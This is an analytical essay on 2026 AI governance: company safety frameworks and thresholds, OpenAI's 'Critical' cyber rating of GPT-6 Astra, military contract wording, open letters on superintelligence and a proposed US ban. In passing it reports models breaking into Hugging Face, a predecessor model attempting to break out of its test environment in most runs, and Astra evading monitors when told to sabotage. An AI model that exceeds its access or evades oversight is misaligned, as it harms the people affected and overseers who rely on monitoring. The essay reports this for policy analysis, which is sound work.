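Industry made its clearest gains in 2026 through ordinary legislation. Parliament and the Council used a public procedure, with votes, to postpone the high-risk rules by at least a year and narrow the definition of "safety component". The 2023 revolt, which domestic AI companies had encouraged, also took place among elected governments. Writing every definition into the Act would have kept the debate public but, judging by these cases, would not have stopped companies from influencing it.

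## Company safety policies and military contracts

The EU's Code of Practice lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. Sixteen AI companies had already promised in May 2024 to make that decision, when they signed up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would publish a framework explaining when severe risks, unless adequately reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". According to a UK government press release, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their thresholds.

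The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the US, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Tech Monitor reported that they had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to write their own. A company could therefore promise to stop before it had decided which risks would require it to. That probably made it easier for Zhipu.ai and its American rivals to sign the same text. But because the commitments were voluntary, a precise threshold might not have deterred many companies from signing.

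By the time the Paris summit opened, at least ten of the original 16 companies had published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and, in draft form, xAI. In Seoul, 27 countries had also agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government. But the companies wrote their thresholds separately, and they differ even on how much harm is too much.

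OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, which includes threats to human existence and the destabilisation of global systems, and gives no figure. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion could count as catastrophic under California's SB 53 but would fall far below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI notes that its other safety work also covers lesser harms.

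### Three policies on cyberattack

The table compares how three companies treat a model that is good at hacking. Google DeepMind's entry describes the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | "High": automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. "Critical": does so against many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold for cyberattack |
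| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, for risk overall |
| What must follow | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified the standard they must meet | Tighter security, and a written safety case before general release | Nothing specific to cyberattack |

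OpenAI's framework does not specify how well defended a target must be to count as "hardened". The difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened" helps determine whether OpenAI may develop a model with ordinary precautions or may have to halt its development. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cyberattack "pretty vague" and the Critical one extremely high.

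Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy, a model met the threshold if it cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, which testers can at least try to estimate. The September version replaced that figure with a harm-based term, "severe scale".

Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research. The company last revised its policy in July 2026 and did not add a threshold for cyberattacks, although three months earlier it had announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed the US government. Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles legal duties in separate documents. It must still assess the risk of cyberattacks because it has signed the EU's Code.

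At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means. Like the European Commission, these people have been delegated the power to define terms, but the terms they define restrict their own employer.

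### How the wording changed

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing one with "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar. Under the revised framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm the rival's release rigorously and judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

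The revision also moved political persuasion out of the framework and dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. Experts were divided on the revision, though some praised the company for publishing an updated framework at all, since no law then required it to.

Anthropic's changes went further. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. The company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years. In October 2024 it dropped a rule that its tests should leave a sixfold safety buffer, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to justify a precise figure. In May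 2025 it decided that its security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal a model.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and withdrew the general commitment to pause. The company now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

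In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and senators later cited broken pledges in arguing for a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic acknowledges that the old policy promised protections regardless of what other developers did, so the change was more than a clarification, even though the company can say it always called the policy a living document.

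Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It makes a similar promise for when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors have strong protections. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is clear or strong, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. If an argument about competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the decision.

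The policy defines "highly capable" in unusual detail. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally give a ninefold gain in a year. Doubling the pace means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

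Anthropic had to revise even this definition in April and July 2026. In July, it addressed the possibility that AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down. Suppose human researchers without such tools could now achieve only a threefold gain, and the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, since a ninefold gain equals two threefold gains in a row, but the overall trend has not sped up, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue instead of accelerating. The argument is plausible, but it means that AI could do half the work of advancing AI without triggering the threshold. The company admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

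These documents also now carry some legal weight, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those rules (OpenAI, 2026). This separation, like Anthropic's use of separate compliance documents, may leave the most demanding promises in texts that regulators find harder to enforce.

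### A "Critical" model

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text lists controls for the High standard but none for the Critical one. In the same text, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

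OpenAI slowed development but did not stop it. After some of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on other models, the latest ones it intended to release. Then, after 7 August, it paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes smaller-scale training going ahead while the largest planned run stayed on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

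Whether this complied with the framework depends on words the framework does not define. On a strict reading, all development should have halted as soon as OpenAI suspected that the model was Critical, and not resumed until the framework contained a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the rule took effect only when it made the rating, and that by then it had decided which safeguards the model needed. The framework doesn't specify whether a standard has to be public or whether anyone else has to approve it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the company as slowing development "as required by" the framework, although the framework's verb is "halt".

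As part of the slowdown, OpenAI moved risky work into isolated environments, delayed research and added monitoring that used roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it watched. At release it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two in public, which had just said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

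The framework permits release once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, another phrase with no numerical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also made no attempt to break into the surrounding systems in a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the protections sufficient as a whole, but another company could apply the framework correctly to the same results and disagree.

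OpenAI's staffing for the framework was also disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies. In August the company said it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

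### Did the model deserve the rating?

Outside evidence mostly supports OpenAI's rating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

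The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This public confirmation came three months after OpenAI released the first model and about two weeks after it launched the second.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its successes "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This finding counts against the rating if "hardened" in OpenAI's framework means what Irregular means by "fully hardened". The rating stands if "hardened" describes a network that follows good practice, as AISI's largely did. OpenAI also cited its own tests, in which Astra built working attacks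 on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, though a sceptic could say that two products are not "many" critical systems.

OpenAI therefore interpreted a vague term against its own short-term interest, which critics of self-regulation would not have predicted. A looser threshold can make this easier, because a cautious company can act without proof on every point. But the rating did not prevent the release, and it also signaled to customers that the model was exceptionally capable. A Critical rating that obliged a company to withhold a finished product for a year would be a harder test.

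### "Fully autonomous weapons" in two contracts

Companies also limit the use of their models through contracts, and early in 2026 one such limit led to an open conflict with the US government. The Defense Department, which was already using Anthropic's models on classified networks, demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described these weapons as ones that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. He said they might one day prove critical to national defence, but he considered current models too unreliable to power them.

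The Department replied that it had no interest in using AI for either purpose. If that was true, Anthropic's exceptions would have hardly restricted its work, and the dispute was mainly about who would decide which uses were allowed in future. Officials objected to a supplier being able to veto a lawful operation, and Anthropic did not want its limits to depend on the government's view of what was lawful.

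On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts its business with military contractors. The same day, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department.

OpenAI's contract allows the Department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but bars it from having the system independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The table applies the two companies' wording to three hypothetical uses.

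| Use | Anthropic's exception | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| A model summarises reports for an officer, who chooses the target | Allowed | Allowed |
| A model directs drones that choose and attack vehicles, and no rule requires human control | Barred | Allowed |
| The same drones, where Department policy requires human control | Barred | Barred |

The two contracts differ in the second row, which may cover many cases. The Department's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". If officials decide that a commander exercised enough judgment by choosing the area and the time limit, the clause may not apply.

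OpenAI could truthfully tell its staff and the public that it had a limit on autonomous weapons, while the Department could truthfully say that it had accepted no limit beyond rules it already had to follow. Constructive ambiguity in a treaty leaves neither side in control of the meaning, but the rules that determine what this contract's clause means come largely from the Department. This made the clause easy for the Department to accept, but it also means the clause does little to restrain the Department.

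In defense of the agreement, OpenAI said the contract held the Department to the laws and policies in force when they signed, so officials could not loosen the limit by rewriting a directive. It also said it would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. These protections might matter more than the clause. OpenAI can enforce the cloud restriction by technical means, although a remote model could still direct drones while they stayed connected.

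OpenAI's wording can also be defended on democratic grounds, because elected officials, unlike company executives, answer to voters for how the military fights. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, two systems on the same ship could follow different rules. The argument would be stronger if Congress had set a clear limit for the contract to refer to.

Anthropic's term was also imprecise. If an officer launches a swarm and can recall it but does not approve individual targets, it is debatable whether the human is "entirely" out of the loop. Governments in Geneva had a similar disagreement about how much control counts as human control. But under Anthropic's wording, the company could have raised the question and withdrawn its model if it disliked the answer.

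Anthropic sued the government in March, and two courts made early rulings without having to define a fully autonomous weapon. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked the measures against the company, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for its public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Department had made under a separate law.

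## Open letters on superintelligence and AI red lines

Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over a few words in a contract because those words would bind them, but an open letter binds nobody. Its organisers can put collecting signatures first and specify as much or as little as they like. Between 2023 and 2025, the organisers of four appeals about advanced AI made very different choices about how much to specify.

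### Four appeals

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It is the most specific of the four letters because it named the activity to pause, a model to compare against and a minimum duration, but it did not say how to measure power. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing GPT-4 took, so a competitor could not have checked whether its next model exceeded the limit.

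The leading laboratories did not pause. Later that year, people who all thought AI was dangerous debated a pause, and Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that they could not agree on what "pause" meant, whether one was possible or whether it would help. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) regrets welcoming the letter, although he never signed it. He complains that critics have used it for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023.

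In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposes no policy. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice such concerns in public.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a think tank, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The organisers asked governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions, but said the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", which scientists and diplomats would have to define.

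The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph, outside the statement proper, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It is unclear whether signatories also endorse that description. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrased the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans". A system might fit that paraphrase even if a few human experts could still beat it at something.

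| Appeal | Demand | Left open | Signatories | Heads of AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | How to measure power | More than 30,000, including Elon Musk | Musk, who launched xAI that July, but not the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | What anyone should do | Hundreds, mostly AI scientists and other public figures | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) |
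| Red lines call, September 2025 | International agreement by the end of 2026 | Which lines | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including 11 former heads of state and ministers | Not those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Who enforces it, and what counts as consensus or buy-in | Over 71,000, from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice | None from the leading US companies |

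The totals do not measure popularity. The red lines organisers review each signatory and accept only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement". Anyone can sign the superintelligence statement, and its total includes 5,000 names from a separate petition. The range of signatories is more informative: the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the superintelligence signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

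The heads of the three leading laboratories signed only the appeal that required nothing of them. They did not sign the red lines call, even though it left its content almost entirely open, so vagueness alone was not enough to attract them. They probably held back because the call demanded enforcement and set a date. Some of their senior staff did sign it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as an organisation.

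### The argument over signing

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had worked in the Trump White House, called the superintelligence statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

Ball's reasoning starts from the first condition, under which the prohibition ends once scientists agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Somebody would have to find out how to do that. With private development banned, governments would need what Ball called a "sanctioned venue and institution" for the work, as the Marketing AI Institute quotes him. Governments, which already have armies and police, would then also control the most powerful technology ever made. Ball thought this sounded like the "worst possible way to build superintelligence". But without global coordination, he expected somebody to build it soon after it became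 possible. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

Several people answered Ball, and thezvi collected the exchange. The blogger Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent as a way to establish that people care before they work out plans. He also asked why even Ball's version of the policy would be worse than doing nothing. Another respondent pointed out that governments routinely ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in one institution. Ball's later debate with FLI president Max Tegmark covered regulation and liability as well as a moratorium, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, so a world laboratory is not the only possible next step.

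Ball's argument against a global ban is stronger than his critics allowed. The ban on cluster munitions protects civilians even though the US and Russia stayed out, because destroyed stockpiles cannot be used. But a ban on superintelligence achieves little if one capable country ignores it. The red lines organisers cite the landmine treaty as proof that smaller states can write binding rules without the great powers, but that precedent is weak for the same reason. A superintelligence ban would have to be enforced against the US and China, and Ball is right that people who sign a two-line statement have not said whether they would accept such enforcement.

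Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" bothered him because he didn't see how existing research could continue under that test. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had assumed that the drafters added the conditions to appeal to people like Ball. A commenter who had signed the 2023 sentence liked the demand for scientific consensus but was put off by the second condition, public support. He thought that the public often opposes good things, and he would not let a poll or a vote decide.

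An OpenAI employee, commenting on a post by Tegmark, called the statement "vague, hard to operationalize" and likely to produce bad laws. He pointed out that people have not agreed on what superintelligence is, or on how developing it differs from developing AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to drive the work into secrecy, which he thought would be terrible for safety.

The introductory paragraph partly answers the complaint about the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't clarify "developing". A company that trains a larger general-purpose model cannot tell beforehand whether it is "developing superintelligence" or just its next product. The same difficulty led American and European legislators to count computing operations.

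Tegmark replied that detailed wording should come after the political will for a ban. He argued that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Another difference is that reformers who disagreed about the right minimum age could still point to a six-year-old in a coal mine as a clear case. No such example of superintelligence exists yet, and the ban is meant to prevent one from being built until its conditions are met.

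The cluster munition campaign is a better precedent for Tegmark, because governments endorsed an undefined phrase and defined it afterwards. But the Norwegian hosts had a deadline, a series of meetings and sympathetic chairs for writing the definition. FLI has no such control over any legislature that takes up its demand.

### Common knowledge of what?

The main defence of the statement is that it was never meant to be a policy. FLI wrote that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose 60 of 100 senators privately want a ban, but each believes that only ten colleagues agree. All 60 may keep quiet, but if they see one another's names on a list, they can act, even though no senator has changed her mind.

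This is a good reason to publish a short text, and it answers the complaint that the statement lacks legal detail, but not the worry that signatories mean different things. If half of the 60 senators want to stop a hypothetical machine that could overpower humanity and the other half want to stop bigger chatbots next year, the list overstates the support for either bill, because each senator has 29 allies rather than the 59 it suggests.

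The table applies two readings of the October 2025 statement to four projects. The narrow reading, roughly the one thezvi gives, forbids an action only if it has a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. The broad reading forbids general progress towards superintelligence.

| Project | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that only predicts protein structures | Allowed | Allowed |
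| Train a general-purpose model somewhat better than today's best | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Let AI agents design and train their own successors | Disputable | Forbidden |
| Build superintelligence in a government laboratory to study its safety | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The simplest way to test whether the signatories share a position would be to send them such a list and ask which projects they want to stop. If nearly all gave the same answers, critics could no longer say that the coalition exists only because of how the letter was worded. If the answers differed, organisers would at least know which ban had the most support. A test that takes less work is to ask people to sign again when circumstances change. thezvi suggested this for the 2023 extinction sentence because he thought many people's views on AI risk had got much worse since.

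The 2023 extinction sentence united people who agreed about the danger but disagreed about what to do, much as "human control" united governments in Geneva. The 2025 superintelligence statement exposed that disagreement. Tegmark divides people who worry about AI into those who want their own company or country to build superintelligence first, as safely as possible, and those who want nobody to race towards it. Both camps signed in 2023. Tegmark said he invited the heads of all the leading US companies to sign the 2025 statement and none did. He counted this as a success because he wanted the public to see the difference between the two camps.

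It is harder to tell why someone did not sign a letter than why someone did. Tegmark reported that somebody at a top AI company would have signed but feared for his career. But the OpenAI employee who criticised the statement thought colleagues had nothing to fear, and recalled no reprisals against those who publicly supported California's SB 1047.

### Polls with different wording

FLI's own polling found that 64% of Americans agreed with the statement's position and 5% favoured the status quo, according to thezvi. Other polls point in a similar direction but cover different questions. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. By contrast, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

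Those results are compatible if people distinguish superintelligence from AI in general, as the statement does. The same results would also be likely if many respondents had no settled view and reacted to the word "superintelligent". President Trump began calling existing AI "superintelligence" that September, which made the word's meaning less stable, so a voter who opposed "superintelligent AI" in October may have been thinking of a chatbot.

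Broad goals get the most support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press poll in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. Few people would say they want AI out of human control, so a legislator can learn little from the eight-in-ten figure about which restrictions voters would accept.

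The best evidence on wording comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. The answer options affected the results a good deal. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. But all five surveys found more negative than positive views, so public unease about AI is evidently not a product of one pollster's phrasing.

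That comparison still can't isolate the effect of wording, because the surveys used different samples and questions. None of them asked about a ban either. To test Ball's claim, a pollster would split one sample at random and show each group a different version, which none of these polls did. One group would see the FLI statement, another a limit on training compute, and a third the FLI prohibition enforced by an international agency that could inspect companies and shut down their computers. If Ball is right, support should fall sharply in the third group. If support held up, that would show that a workable version can be popular too.

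### The executives at the UN

On 23 September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if badly managed, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Both men were in effect reaffirming the 2023 sentence.

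They also went beyond it. Both wanted governments to set safeguards and to prevent one company or country from monopolising the technology. Amodei asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The first request is close to one of the red lines campaign's examples and is probably the easiest to accept, since nearly every government has already renounced such weapons. The reported requests did not include a prohibition on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in a bill unveiled the same day (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

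The US rejected even the milder ideas. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure", an objection that a clearer definition would not have resolved.

FLI replied to the week's speeches with the kind of detail it had left out of its statement a year earlier. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) asked every country to require licenses before development and before release, hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and halt recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Tegmark had promised this order, with broad agreement first and specifics later. But Aguirre, by then FLI's president and chief executive, issued the demands in his own name. The 71,000 people who signed the 2025 statement have not endorsed them, and some of its conservative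 signatories might well object to licensing.

### The red lines deadline

By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement that the red lines call had asked for. The organisers' account of the first year lists contacts with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in six months. They write that every workshop "independently" arrived at the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. These areas overlap heavily with the campaign's published examples, so the agreement may not have been very independent. The workshops also agreed on subjects rather than on specific red lines, much as governments have agreed since 2013 that autonomous weapons deserve discussion.

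The campaign's examples still need much more precise wording. One would ban the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI could argue that its release of GPT-6 Astra was controlled because it held back the most advanced hacking functions, and a campaigner could disagree. Another example would ban systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company could comply simply by authorising the work.

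Political leaders moved in the campaign's direction. On 21 September, 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They declared that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and proposed exploring an international institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not name a threshold. Turkey's foreign minister signed less than three weeks after Turkey insisted in Geneva that its agreement on human control of weapons created no new legal standard.

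Three days later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) welcomed the leaders' call, which more than 27 had signed by then. It urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely" and to open negotiations on thresholds immediately. The campaigners had moved from an open list to one priority, and a company could no longer escape the limit just by authorising the work. After four days, 22 organisations and nine individuals had backed the narrower text, far fewer than the original call. Ball would predict this lower support, but the original call's organisers had a year to collect names.

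The next declaration had more signatories from industry and no red lines. On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. This delegates the definition to those authorities, and where they have set no standards, the promise to comply requires nothing. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration contained no shared risk limits and reports CeSIA's complaint that it lacked teeth. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, even though the declaration set no such limits.

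American opposition explains why there was no worldwide agreement, but not why the willing governments failed to agree on red lines among themselves. The red lines organisers had suggested that they do so through a joint statement by ministers to launch treaty negotiations, and this did not need American approval. The leaders who signed in September may have lacked an agreed list to adopt, or they may have preferred a text that committed them to nothing, and their signatures are consistent with either explanation.

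On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline falls almost eleven months after the date by which the campaigners wanted enforceable red lines.

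## The US bill to ban superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence but did not draft one. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released its text on 23 September. The Senate version is S. 5493. The statement's signatories risked nothing by misunderstanding a word in it, but if the bill became law, people who misread it could face up to 20 years in prison. Their companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

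The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and it would pause work on advanced AI. The bans are defined in words, but the pause has a numerical threshold, so a developer can work out whether it applies to its next model. It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

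### Two routes into the ban

On 3 September, Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in many fields or kinds of work, or if it could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

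The word "match" set the first test low. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted that superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals human reasoning. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If it does count, the summary's definition covered a product already on sale.

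The sponsors may not have intended this. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on the same date, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass" human intelligence. News accounts of the 23 September text also describe the test as exceeding human ability, and Stan adds that it applies to "most domains or tasks". The sponsors had apparently dropped "match", and they had added the destruction of humanity to the second test.

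The table compares these versions with the description that accompanied the 2025 statement, using four invented systems.

| System | 3 September summary | 23 September text, as reported | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as a typical graduate at most office work | Banned | Not banned by the first test | Not superintelligence |
| Better than typical graduates at most office work, but worse than the best specialists | Banned | Depends which humans count | Not superintelligence |
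| Far better than every human at nearly everything | Banned | Banned | Superintelligence |
| Able to wipe out humanity with an engineered virus, but poor at most other tasks | Banned by the second test | Banned by the second test | Not superintelligence |

In the second row, the 2025 description refers to "all humans", which is demanding but clear, but "human cognitive performance" is ambiguous. It could mean the performance of an average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and current models may already outperform an average adult in most written tasks.

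The last row shows why the sponsors wanted a second test. A narrow system might be extremely dangerous without being generally intelligent, and the 2025 description would not cover it. But nobody can safely run an experiment to see whether a system could disempower humanity, so regulators would have to infer this from lesser abilities, such as hacking and persuasion. Experts disagree about how much a system could do by combining those abilities.

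### "Can easily be modified to exhibit"

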